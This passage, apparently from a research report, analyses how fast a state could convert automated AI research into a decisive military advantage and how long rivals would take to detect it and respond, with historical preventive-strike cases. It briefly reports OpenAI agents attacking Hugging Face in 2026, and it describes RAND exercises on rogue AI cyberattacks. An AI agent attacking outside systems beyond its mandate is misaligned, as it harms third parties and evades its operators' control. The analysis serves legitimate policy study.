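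Even if interceptors became cheaper, making and launching 100,000 of them would still take time. AI could speed up the design of the interceptors and their guidance software, but nobody could test the whole system against a real attack. The rival would also be looking for ways around it. Fearon suggests that Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it feared American missile defences.

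### Industrial growth

Faster industrial growth would shorten every route that needs hardware. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a self-described rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect this growth to start later and go more slowly than the intelligence explosion. Once engineers have trained a powerful AI system, they can run millions of copies, but making millions of robots would take years.

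In the first stage, AI would direct human workers, perhaps through cameras and microphones they wear. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would produce twice as much, better-run companies would triple output, and former office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold "within a few years", according to the summary of *The Industrial Explosion*.

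After that, robots would build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots would double in about a year at first, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Damon Binder used tables of what each industry buys from the others and reached a similar figure for how fast a self-replicating economy would grow.

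A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or ten years at a constant pace of one doubling a year. If robots also became cheaper to make, growth would accelerate. Learning rates for the economy as a whole suggest that the doubling time would halve after every three doublings, which would cut the total to about 5.4 years. In the earlier illustration of the feedback equation, a thousandfold gain in software efficiency took 15.5 months.

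Industry might be slow to begin this growth. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that existing supplies of precision gears would limit production to about 500,000 a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030. They leave out robots building robots, which would matter more once many capable robots were at work.

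### Why nuclear retaliation might survive

Even an enormous industrial lead might not overcome a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with the United States' or China's but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To gain a decisive advantage over such a state, an attacker would have to disable almost all of its nuclear weapons at once, or stop almost all of those it fired in return.

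Fearon thinks that even a superintelligence would struggle to do either. Some information is unavailable. If a general chooses a plan by tossing a coin in private, no amount of intelligence can predict the choice before the order goes out. A disarming strike would also depend on thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together under real conditions. Suppose an attack has 1,000 essential steps and each works 99.9% of the time. If failures are independent, the attack has only a 37% chance of success. AI might make each step more reliable, but without a realistic test the attacker would not know by how much.

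The defender can make the attack even harder. It can isolate its command networks more thoroughly, encrypt its messages with printed tables of random codes, and programme its missiles before launch so that there is no signal to hijack. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States and Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces. A state could even hide nuclear weapons inside the attacker's territory. Fearon acknowledges that some of these countermeasures would create new dangers.

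Winter-Levy also says his argument does not depend critically on how soon advanced AI arrives. But many of the countermeasures take time, and if a defender needed three years to build them while the threat matured in two, the defender would be vulnerable for a year. He thinks the critical question is whether states can adapt as quickly as AI progress turns into military advantage. A fast takeoff makes a period of vulnerability more likely, but slow bureaucracies could cause one even without a fast takeoff.

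### A sudden or secret capability

Pimpale estimates that a state could become able to disarm a nuclear rival two to five years after gaining a large enough lead in AI. The estimate is a personal judgement within a qualitative analysis. He sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038, with AI that can do most programming and routine office work but is not necessarily superintelligent. He argues that the defender would develop countermeasures, but that an attacker with better AI could overcome them faster than the defender could replace them.

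Secrecy would make the attacker's task easier. In peacetime, most nuclear weapons are in known places, such as silos, ports, airfields and garrisons, and only the submarines at sea are hidden. A defender that learned of the danger could send more submarines to sea and disperse its mobile launchers. Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most technically feasible kind of attack.

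Some of the preparation could stay hidden. An AI system might make an important discovery inside a data centre without outsiders noticing, which Pruet and colleagues list among the main uncertainties. Cyber tools and better analysis of existing intelligence would also be hard to observe. Winter-Levy points out that large satellite networks and missile defences would be hard to hide. An attacker might still disguise their purpose. Pimpale suggests that orbiting weapons could pose as a data centre in space, but he calls secrecy inherently risky because espionage could expose the plan. An attacker that built openly might persuade its rival to give in without a war, but would give the rival longer to prepare countermeasures.

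### The warheads that would survive

The disagreement between Fearon and Pimpale depends mainly on how many surviving warheads an attacker would accept. If the attacker would accept none, it would need to track every submarine and have a missile defence able to stop any missiles that survived the attack. Both require large amounts of equipment, so production time would largely determine when the attacker gained the advantage, and the construction would be hard to hide.

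Pimpale thinks some governments might be prepared to lose a city or two, and an attacker like that would need much less. Better intelligence analysis, cyber attacks and the weapons it already had might be enough against some rivals. Nearly all the new work would then be in software, so the capability could arrive suddenly and in secret. However, a strike that destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 1,000 warheads would still leave 50. Lalwani also doubts that a president would trust an AI system's account of where every Chinese nuclear weapon was.

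Secrecy and production time matter mainly because they affect this number. Secrecy keeps it down by preventing the defender from dispersing its forces. Faster production lets the attacker build more sensors and interceptors before the defender can adapt, but one missed submarine could still carry 200 warheads.

The time to decisive advantage therefore depends on how the target state deploys its missiles. If the state always has several missile submarines at sea, gaining the advantage probably requires years of construction after the software is ready, unless AI also makes construction much faster. It could take much less time if the state keeps its submarines in port and its launchers in garrisons, but only until the state changes that practice.

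The estimates below cannot be summed to get a total time to decisive advantage, because they have different starting points and assumptions, and some of the work could happen in parallel.

| Route | Slowest step | Time estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Getting into isolated systems that the attacker can't rehearse on | No estimate for the operation; about 3 months to train each new AI model, according to Davidson and colleagues |
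| New weapons | Building factories, then training forces to use the weapons | 6–9 months for a factory at best in China and usually 2 years or more in the West, according to Denain and Rivière; no estimate for training |
| Locating submarines | Deploying sensors across the oceans | No separate estimate; part of the 2–5 years that Pimpale gives for a full disarming capability |
| Locating mobile missiles | Overcoming decoys and concealment | No estimate for better analysis of existing data; new satellites fall within the same 2–5 years |
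| Missile defence | Making and launching thousands of interceptors | No separate estimate; part of the same 2–5 years |
| Industrial growth | Building robots and factories | A few years for a tenfold rise in output, then about a year for robots to double at first, according to Davidson and Hadshar |

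## When a rival government would notice

A rival could watch the leader build the sensors and interceptors needed for a disarming strike, but the rival's detection lag starts earlier, when AI systems take over most of the research inside a few companies. That shift need not change anything outside those companies, so the rival has to infer it from indirect signs. Some of these are easy to observe but reveal little about automation, while others would reveal a great deal but require access to a company's internal records.

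### Data centres, power and chips

Data centres are the easiest sign to see. Frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja note in AI Frontiers that the buildings are so large and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. A government with satellites can find the sites, follow their construction, and use the cooling equipment and power lines to estimate how much electricity each one could use. Dividing that by the power a single chip needs gives a rough number of chips, which the government can check against sales and import records.

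These figures measure how much computing power a country has, but not how the country uses it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold imagines the United States watching China stockpile advanced chips. American officials conclude that China is surging ahead and activate their sabotage plans, but China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

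Counting chips can also lead a government to underestimate a rival. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost considerably less to develop and needed much less infrastructure than leading American models. Its developers partly credited better algorithms. Arnold quotes a report that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise.

Arnold wants governments to track new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data, along with talent and energy. Algorithms and architectures may be better guides to progress than buildings, but they exist as ideas and computer files, so a government usually needs a source inside the company to learn about them before publication.

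### Software progress on existing chips

A company that uses 100,000 chips to answer customers' questions could move half of them to automated research without changing how the building looks, and the chips may draw about as much power as before. If the AI researchers find a better training method, the company can use it without buying anything. In the earlier illustration of the feedback equation, software became ten times as efficient in about ten months with no extra compute. A government that tracked only buildings, power and chips would have recorded no change. Customers might notice slower answers or higher prices, but companies have many other reasons to raise prices.

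Public releases come too late to be a good guide. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use the relevant systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research without outsiders knowing.

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also notes that further training and new scaffolding can extend a model's abilities after its main training ends, in ways that even its developers don't fully foresee. A foreign government could therefore steal a complete set of test results and still misjudge what the model could do a few months later. Knowing a model's purpose wouldn't help much either, because a model that is very good at ordinary programming will probably be useful for AI research too.

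The dispute over compute bottlenecks matters for detection as well as speed. If AI research can't accelerate without many more chips, the company has to buy them and build data centres to house them, which a rival can observe. If existing chips are enough, progress is faster and harder to see. That shortens the time to decisive advantage and lengthens the detection lag, so a government shouldn't expect one to make up for the other.

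### Publications, staff and automation figures

Published research is easy to collect but hard to interpret. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced. According to Li and colleagues, these made up 372 families of related results, and the maintainers withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. Outsiders learned from the release that OpenAI had a model capable of this work, but only after the model had done it. A rival can't tell from the number of manuscripts how many of the results are important or correct, or from a model's skill at mathematics how much AI research a company has automated. A lack of publications is also weak evidence, since companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret.

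Staff movements could reveal a secret government project. If many leading researchers left their companies and stopped appearing in public, a rival would have good reason to be suspicious. *Superintelligence Strategy* includes scientists' professional activities among the things to watch, as Arnold notes. But a company that automates its research adds AI systems instead of people, so its research effort could multiply while its headcount stayed the same.

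The most direct evidence is the share of research that AI systems do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests tracking the share of code commits (saved changes to a program) and experiments that AI agents complete, alongside broader measures of the pace of progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes various metrics and recommends prioritizing those that researchers have neglected. Counting code commits ignores how important each change is. AI systems could write 95% of a company's code while people still chose every research direction.

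Even an accurate figure can be interpreted in different ways. CSET notes that some people see the current use of AI in AI research as the start of a self-improving loop, while others compare it to the move from paper to spreadsheets. Chan and colleagues want governments to learn both how much of the research AI systems contribute and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. A high AI share would support the spreadsheet comparison if algorithms weren't improving any faster, but would be much more worrying if they were improving faster each quarter.

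Anthropic and OpenAI published some automation figures in 2026, but they chose which ones to publish and could stop at any time. Chan and colleagues suggest standardised reports to governments and independent auditors. If those reports went only to a company's own government, a foreign rival would have to steal them or get them under an agreement.

### Espionage and the dispute over MAIM

A well-placed spy could collect most of these figures, but MAIM's critics and defenders disagree about whether states can rely on such spying. Arnold argues that MAIM requires the United States and China to observe each other's progress, and that both are likely to make mistakes. Either country could miss a breakthrough and let the other gain dominance, or it might respond to a false alarm with needless sabotage and provoke retaliation.

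Besides objecting that the indicators are weak, Arnold thinks a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before a rival had a clear picture. A rival would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that are developing frontier models, each decentralised to some degree. Spying would also lead each side to tighten its secrecy, and either might spread false information that understated its progress. Discovering a spy could raise tensions, because the same operation can monitor a laboratory and steal its methods.

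Hendrycks and Khoja reply in AI Frontiers that intelligence agencies routinely spy on their rivals' technology, even when little is at stake. They call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax", which leaves information there vulnerable to well-resourced states. They also answer David Abecassis, a critic who argues that fully autonomous AI research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. They write that most projections put the transition at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time.

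Delaney also expects American security to be too weak to stop China from following technical developments. He accepts that a sudden algorithmic breakthrough could catch China off guard, but he would be surprised by one because progress has been fairly steady.

The reply makes a good case that states could see into most laboratories in 2025. It is less convincing about later years, because laboratories can improve their security and the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to. Arnold already sees some signs of improvement. He also thinks that spying on laboratories is easier for China than for the United States, since American security has been poor and Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. Leading Chinese companies increasingly release open models, which gives outsiders some view of their work, but the United States might still take longer to detect automated research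 in China than the reverse.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That may be a fair defence of MAIM as a policy, but it gives no reason to expect a shorter detection lag.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections, so that no state had to rely on spying alone. MIRI finds this argument circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish automated research that it can't detect, and it would need the inspections to detect it. MIRI suggests basing deterrence on things that are easier to monitor, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres. A government would notice these much sooner, but it would be reacting to the means of automating research, perhaps years before anyone used them for that.

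The officials who receive good intelligence also have to believe it. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models can lead to superintelligence. Sceptical officials might read an accurate report about automated research in America and conclude that it described ordinary software tools.

### What a perfect observer could tell

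Even a rival that learned of every improvement immediately would need time to tell whether progress was steady or accelerating. Li and colleagues calculate how long this would take, using the version of the feedback equation in which improvements arrive at random times.

With steady progress, improvements of equal size arrive at a constant average rate, which produces ordinary exponential growth. With accelerating progress, each improvement makes later ones arrive faster. If an improvement raises software efficiency by a fraction h, it multiplies the arrival rate by (1 + h)^ε. The natural logarithm of that factor is

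ℓ = ε · ln(1 + h)

For improvements of 10% and the illustrative ε of 0.39, ℓ is about 0.037, so each improvement raises the arrival rate by just under 4%.

An effect that small is hard to notice until it has built up. At the starting rate that Li and colleagues assume, a 10% improvement arrives every 19 days on average. The tenth improvement would arrive after an average of 6.2 months with steady progress and 5.3 months with accelerating progress, but chance alone typically moves the date by around two months.

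Li and colleagues have the observer wait for n improvements and then make a single decision. They ask how large n must be to keep the chance of error at or below a chosen level, both for mistaking steady progress for acceleration and for the reverse. Let z be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with that probability, which is 1.645 for a 5% error. The kth improvement after the start contributes evidence roughly in proportion to (kℓ)², so the total evidence grows with ℓ²n³. When ℓ is small, the error falls to the chosen level at about ℓ²n³ = 12z². Solving for n gives

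n* ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

At 5% error and with 10% improvements, this is 3.19 × 8.98, or about 29 improvements. Li and colleagues' exact calculation gives 30. The thirtieth improvement arrives after 11.4 months on average, when the software would be about 17 times as efficient as at the start. The model's curve is expected to reach infinity at 17.0 months.

The result depends heavily on the size of each improvement, as the figures for a 5% error show.

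| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Expected months until the decision | Expected months left | 90% range for the months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.4–10.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4–6.9 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 0.9–2.8 |
| 900% (a tenfold gain) | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 |

An observer has a long record early on if progress comes in many small improvements, but if it comes in a few large jumps, most of the expected time passes before the observer has seen enough jumps to compare them. The last two columns show the time until the model's infinite point, which may not be when a decisive advantage is reached.

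Li and colleagues chose assumptions that favour the observer. It knows the initial rate of progress and how strong any acceleration would be, and its record begins exactly when the acceleration would begin. They expect, but haven't proved, that an observer who didn't know the initial rate would need to see about 1.59 times as many improvements. With 10% improvements, the formula would then give about 45, which the observer would reach nearly 14 months into the expected 17. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations would guarantee a low error rate.

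Real observers also have to infer improvements from manuscripts, experiments and model releases, often without knowing which of these made AI research more productive. However, the formula applies only to an observer whose only evidence is the timing of improvements, so a spy who obtained a company's own analysis of its progress might reach the right answer sooner.

### Uncertainty about the time remaining

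Even after confirming the acceleration, the observer wouldn't know exactly when it would end. In Li and colleagues' model, each improvement multiplies all later arrival rates by the same factor, so the rest of the process is always a faster copy of the whole. The uncertainty therefore stays in proportion to the time remaining.

If each improvement doubles efficiency, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current expected wait for the next doubling, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times that wait. For example, when the expected wait is one month, about two to seven months are likely to remain.

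Li and colleagues use this result to calculate when a government must begin its response. If each improvement is a doubling, a government that wants a 95% chance of finishing in time must begin while the expected wait for the next doubling is at least its response time divided by 2.148. For a 12-month response, that wait is 5.6 months. In their example, the wait starts at 4.5 months, so a government that needs 12 months would have less than a 95% chance even if it began on the first day.

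For the 4-month response in the earlier invented case, the wait must be at least 1.9 months, so the government would have to begin before the fourth doubling. The statistical test needs nine doublings to reach a 5% error. A government that insisted on that standard of proof would probably act too late, even with perfect information about every improvement.

### Discovery and disclosure in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how long discovery and disclosure can take. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, it traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. In a case involving Australia's Medicare system, the access took place on 18 June and the report reached Australia 84 days later, on 10 September.

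These intervals only roughly indicate how long a rival would take to detect automated research. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, so OpenAI had a specific event to investigate and could search its own records. A foreign government looking for automated research might have neither advantage. The Medicare interval ends with a report to Australia, so it may include time when somebody already knew but had not yet reported it. An intelligence agency might learn of an event before anyone reported it. But both incidents came to light, and nobody can measure the lag for an incident that remains undiscovered.

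Measurements of automation itself are a closer comparison. OpenAI published its mid-August figure for agent use on 6 September, about three weeks later. METR's investigation inside Anthropic took 11 weeks and left wide uncertainty, even though the company cooperated. A rival government without that cooperation would probably need longer, unless it had already stolen the same data.

### Ambiguous and unambiguous warning

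Military planners distinguish between ambiguous and unambiguous warning, and the distinction fits this problem. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2025) describes ambiguous warning as knowing that something is coming without being sure what or when. For example, a government might see a rival mobilise its troops but not know where they will go. With unambiguous warning, the government knows what will happen, when and how, ideally a few days to a week in advance. Copple, a defence researcher, considers that a very high bar. In one meeting Copple attended, American military planners argued over how to define unambiguous warning and disagreed more at the end than at the start.

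The intelligence analyst Cynthia Grabo argues in *Strategic Warning* that the evidence of a coming attack often becomes less clear as the attack approaches. The easiest preparations to see are large troop movements and deliveries of supplies, which may begin weeks or months ahead. After that, the attacker can more or less choose when to strike, and the remaining steps, such as staff meetings and final orders, leave little for outsiders to detect. Japan watched Soviet forces gather in the Far East for about seven months and correctly judged that they would be ready to attack at any time after 1 August 1945. The Japanese army in Manchuria still had no immediate warning of the attack, which came around midnight on 8 August.

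Attackers also change their plans. Grabo cites a study of 162 military operations with planned start dates, in which only about 51% began on schedule and 44% began late. Each postponement can make an accurate warning look like a false alarm. For at least a year before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American intelligence received about one report a month of an attack planned for a particular date. The report of a June attack seemed no more credible than the others.

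A rival government could watch companies build data centres and install chips over several years. Once the hardware was in place, a company could hand its research over to AI systems with little more than internal instructions. The rival might miss this handover even if it had correctly expected it for years. Repeated false claims that an intelligence explosion had begun could also make officials less likely to believe a true one.

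Copple advises planners to treat unambiguous warning as useful but not necessary, because a government that waits for confirmation usually gets it only when it is attacked. With AI, the confirmation might be a cyber operation or weapon that the government could no longer resist. Acting sooner means accepting more false alarms.

Under Li and colleagues' formula, with 10% improvements, an observer that accepted a 20% chance of error instead of 5% would need about 18 improvements instead of 29. It could decide after a little over 8 months instead of 11, but more of its alarms would be false. If only one in ten suspected explosions were real, about two-thirds of its alarms would be genuine at 5% error, and fewer than a third at 20%.

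## How long governments take to decide on and carry out preventive strikes

A government that accepts an alarm as genuine still has to choose a response, prepare it and carry it out. No state is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to prevent a decisive advantage, so the closest evidence on response time comes from decisions about nuclear weapons and the plants that make them. For several of these decisions, we know roughly when the government had firm evidence, when it chose a response and when it acted.

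The comparison is imperfect because a reactor is a single building that takes years to construct, while a company can spread AI research across several data centres. But in both cases officials have to check the intelligence, agree on an aim, deal with allies and get their forces ready.

### Cuba, 1962

In July 1962 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly agreed with Fidel Castro to place nuclear missiles in Cuba, according to the State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*. *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) reports that John McCone, the director of the CIA, raised the possibility of Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba on 10 August and repeated it to President Kennedy on 22 and 23 August. On 29 August a U-2 spy plane photographed anti-aircraft missiles on the island. McCone took them as a sign that the Soviet Union wanted to stop American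 reconnaissance. Most other officials took them for ordinary military aid, of a kind the Soviet Union had already sent to other countries.

After this discovery, Washington watched Cuba less closely. The same type of missile had brought down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk feared the uproar that another loss would cause. On 10 September he and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, got the CIA to replace a planned flight over the island with four safer ones, two over international waters and two crossing only small parts of central and eastern Cuba. The CIA usually called off a flight if it expected more than 25% cloud cover, and it was hurricane season, so the new schedule took far longer to complete.

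Recognisable missile equipment reached the area around San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, on 17 or 18 September. The Americans identified it on 15 October, about four weeks later. On 4 October McCone had protested against the restrictions, but the State Department won agreement to study alternatives to the U-2 first, which delayed matters by several more days. According to *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux* (2013), he demanded sweeping overflights but got one curtailed flight over western Cuba. Keeley (2022) writes that accumulating reports from agents led up to that flight. Holland thinks historians have made this process look smoother than it was.

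The government moved much faster once it had the photographs. The U-2 began crossing Cuba at 7:37 a.m. on Sunday 14 October (Kent, 1972, *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*). Analysts identified the missile sites the next day, and Kennedy saw the evidence on 16 October. The JFK Library notes that he kept to his official schedule to avoid alarming the public. That gave him almost a week to deliberate in private.

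During the Cuban Missile Crisis, all the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an air strike followed by an invasion. Kennedy favoured at least a limited air strike by the end of the first day and turned to a naval blockade only on 20 October, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *A Short History of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He announced the blockade on 22 October and signed the order the next day, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. It began at 10 a.m. on 24 October, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, ten days after the U-2 flight.

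The blockade could stop new weapons from arriving, but it could not remove the missiles already in Cuba. On 26 October, when the missile sites were close to ready, Kennedy told his advisers that only an attack seemed likely to remove the missiles, but he gave diplomacy a little more time. Two days later, Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw them. The blockade continued until 20 November, by which time the Soviet Union had also agreed to withdraw its bombers. Counting from 15 October, the response took 13 days if measured to Khrushchev's announcement, or 36 days if measured to the end of the blockade.

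This speed depended on forces and surveillance that already existed. *Cordon of Steel* (Utz, 1993) describes monthly U-2 flights over Cuba and naval patrols that photographed Soviet ships between the Bosporus and the Caribbean. Cuba was also only 90 miles from the United States.

### Iraq, Syria and Iran

Israel took much longer to act against Osirak, an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad. France had agreed in the mid-1970s to supply it, so Israel knew about the project for years. Israeli diplomats tried to persuade France to stop, and in April 1979 saboteurs, widely believed to be Israeli, damaged the reactor's core in a French port. The air force was already planning a raid when the cabinet approved one in principle on 28 October 1980.

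Prime Minister Menachem Begin set the raid for 10 May 1981 but postponed it after the opposition leader, Shimon Peres, urged him to call it off. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June, a little over seven months after the cabinet vote. Begin wanted to strike before Iraq started the reactor, because bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material.

In Syria, the long delay came before detection. American intelligence officials later estimated that Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert around 2001. Israel obtained photographs from inside it about six years later, in March 2007. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert shared the evidence with Washington and asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site.

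American analysts agreed that the building was a reactor, but they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel and had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. In July, Bush told Olmert that he preferred diplomacy, and he later wrote in his memoirs that he could not justify an attack on that basis. Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September, about six months after it obtained the photographs.

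Iran's enrichment programme had been public knowledge since 2002. On 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked it, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that he had ordered the operation in November 2024 and first scheduled it for the end of April. The United States was negotiating with Iran in the meantime, and President Trump had set a 60-day limit on the talks, which by his count expired the day before the attack.

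American bombers joined the war on 22 June, nine days after Israel's first strikes. The White House said on 19 June that Trump would decide within two weeks, and he gave the order within about two days. But the United States had been working on the target, Iran's deeply buried enrichment plant at Fordow, for about 15 years. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that a Pentagon agency had assigned an officer to study the plant in 2009. The agency found that the United States had no bomb able to destroy it, and specialists spent years developing and testing one.

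The table separates the stages as far as the dates allow. It includes North Korea's Yongbyon complex, which the United States considered bombing in 1994 but did not. Some preparation overlapped with the decision, so the lengths of the stages can't be added together.

| Case | Detection | Decision | Preparation | Action | Firm evidence or formal decision to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 (United States) | About 4 weeks after equipment reached San Cristóbal | 16–20 October | Surveillance and nearby forces already in place; 4 more days after the decision | Blockade from 24 October | 9 days from identification |
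| Osirak, 1981 (Israel) | Project known from the mid-1970s | Cabinet approval on 28 October 1980 | Began before the vote; first date set for 10 May | Strike on 7 June 1981 | Just over 7 months from approval |
| Yongbyon, 1994 (United States) | Suspicions from 1992; removal of reactor fuel in May 1994 | Weeks of debate, to mid-June | Strike plan ready; reinforcements under discussion | None | No strike |
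| Syria, 2007 (Israel) | About 6 years, ending in March 2007 | March to early September, including the American refusal in July | Alongside the decision | Strike on 6 September | About 6 months from the photographs |
| Iran, 2025 (Israel) | Programme public since 2002 | November 2024, by Netanyahu's account | About 5 months to the first planned date | Strikes from 13 June | About 7 months from the order |
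| Iran, 2025 (United States) | As above | About 8 days into the war | Study of Fordow since 2009 | Strike on 22 June | 9 days from Israel's first strikes |

### What took the time

Officials spent much of the time confirming the facts. In Cuba, the delay came from restrictions on the flights that could have confirmed them. In the Syrian case, the two governments agreed on what the building was but disagreed about its purpose. A government watching a rival's data centres could likewise have good evidence that AI systems are doing research but little evidence of what their owner intends.

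The United States spent little time talking to its allies in 1962. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Kennedy's officials briefed Congress and foreign leaders on the day of his speech, when he had already decided. Kent's article describes how American officials then presented the photographs abroad. In 2007, Israel spent far longer talking to its main ally, the United States, because it hoped the Americans would carry out the attack themselves.

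Legal questions affected the choice of action in the Cuban missile crisis but didn't delay the decision for long. A blockade implied a state of war, so Kennedy called the operation a "quarantine". The word also helped him win the support of the Organization of American States. He ordered plans for an air strike at the same time, so that planning would not have to start over if the quarantine failed.

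Governments also waited on purpose. Israel could postpone the Osirak raid by four weeks because the reactor was not yet running, and in 2025 it let the American talks run out before it attacked. A government in more of a hurry could probably have acted sooner in both cases, so the seven months are not a minimum. AI research may have no deadline as clear as a reactor's start-up.

Counting from the final decision understates how long governments took to act. American bombers struck within about a day of Trump's order because other people had spent years choosing the aim points and building the bombs. A government that began planning only when it detected automated AI research would have to do that work within its warning time.

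### Threats that ended without a strike

A list of completed strikes leaves out governments that considered one and held back, as the United States did in 1994. In May of that year, North Korea began removing fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon, and that fuel could have given it plutonium for several bombs. William Perry, then the American defence secretary, later wrote that the Pentagon had a detailed plan to strike the site and was highly confident of destroying it. The danger was that a strike might lead to war, and Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery.

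On 16 June 1994 President Clinton and his advisers were discussing reinforcements when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that North Korea would freeze its nuclear programme. The United States and North Korea signed an agreement in October. It later collapsed, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. American officials had also studied an attack on China's nuclear programme and decided against it before China's first test in October 1964.

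Most nuclear programmes were never attacked. The table includes only governments that eventually struck, so averaging its intervals would give a misleading forecast. A government that was still deliberating when its opportunity closed is missing because it has no strike date, even though its response time was longer than its warning time. The completed cases show how fast some governments moved once they were willing to attack, but not how likely a government is to become willing.

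### Correct warnings and late responses

A correct warning can also have no effect. McCone warned about missiles in Cuba about five weeks before the equipment reached San Cristóbal. He reasoned that the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear missiles and would try to catch up, but he had no direct evidence. He further weakened his case by suggesting that the United States fake an attack on its own base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. Holland reports that Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's estimates board, later said McCone would have faced opposition from the whole intelligence community and the president's four leading experts on the Soviet Union.

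Kenneth Keating, a Republican senator, also claimed there were missiles in Cuba. According to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, he refused to give McCone details, and many in Kennedy's cabinet dismissed the claims as partisan. Both men turned out to be right, but in August a careful official had fair reasons to doubt them.

An essay in The Cipher Brief by a former American intelligence officer argues that correct warnings often fail to make governments act in time. Its main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. American agencies identified the likely invasion and its timing, published much of the intelligence and sent the CIA's director to Moscow. Governments planned sanctions beforehand, but imposed the most serious ones and greatly increased weapons deliveries only after Russian forces crossed the border.

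The essay blames the incentives of the people who receive warnings. A leader who acts on a false warning faces visible, personal consequences, while many people share the blame for ignoring a true one. Decision-makers may also be unsure what a phrase such as "high confidence" asks them to do, and often no single office is responsible for turning a warning into action. Managers at the company where the author led an intelligence team did act on the warning and moved staff out of danger before the invasion.

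This is an opinion piece, and its examples are warnings that came true. A fair test would also count the false warnings that officials were right to ignore. Still, the incentive it describes would be especially strong with AI, since an official who ordered an attack on a rival's data centres because of a false alarm might have started a war for nothing. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, concludes from a literature review and expert consultations that a warning must persuade decision-makers and leave them time to decide and act.

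### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

Researchers at RAND have tried to find out how American officials might handle an AI crisis. Their Day After AGI exercises simulate a meeting of the president's senior national security advisers after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people). *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour session for 10 to 16 players, who do not prepare beforehand, with a facilitator acting as the national security adviser. The players hear a briefing on a crisis, discuss what to recommend to the president, and then respond to a new development.

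RAND had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders by the time its first report appeared, according to RAND's Rich Girven. Four sessions on a cyberattack by rogue AI systems had 50 players, whom Smith and colleagues list as seven current or former heads of government departments or similarly senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later set of ten sessions, on an AI-designed virus, had 119 participants.

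Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, is the scenario closest to a takeoff race. Players first learned from American intelligence that China's leaders had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed that it had already done so and asked for government support (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

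The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what they took artificial general intelligence to be. Players who thought the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

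In the cyberattack scenario, players wanted to mobilise against China if it was responsible, but if a rogue AI system was responsible, they needed China's help quickly to stop the system from spreading. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive and preventive measures. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

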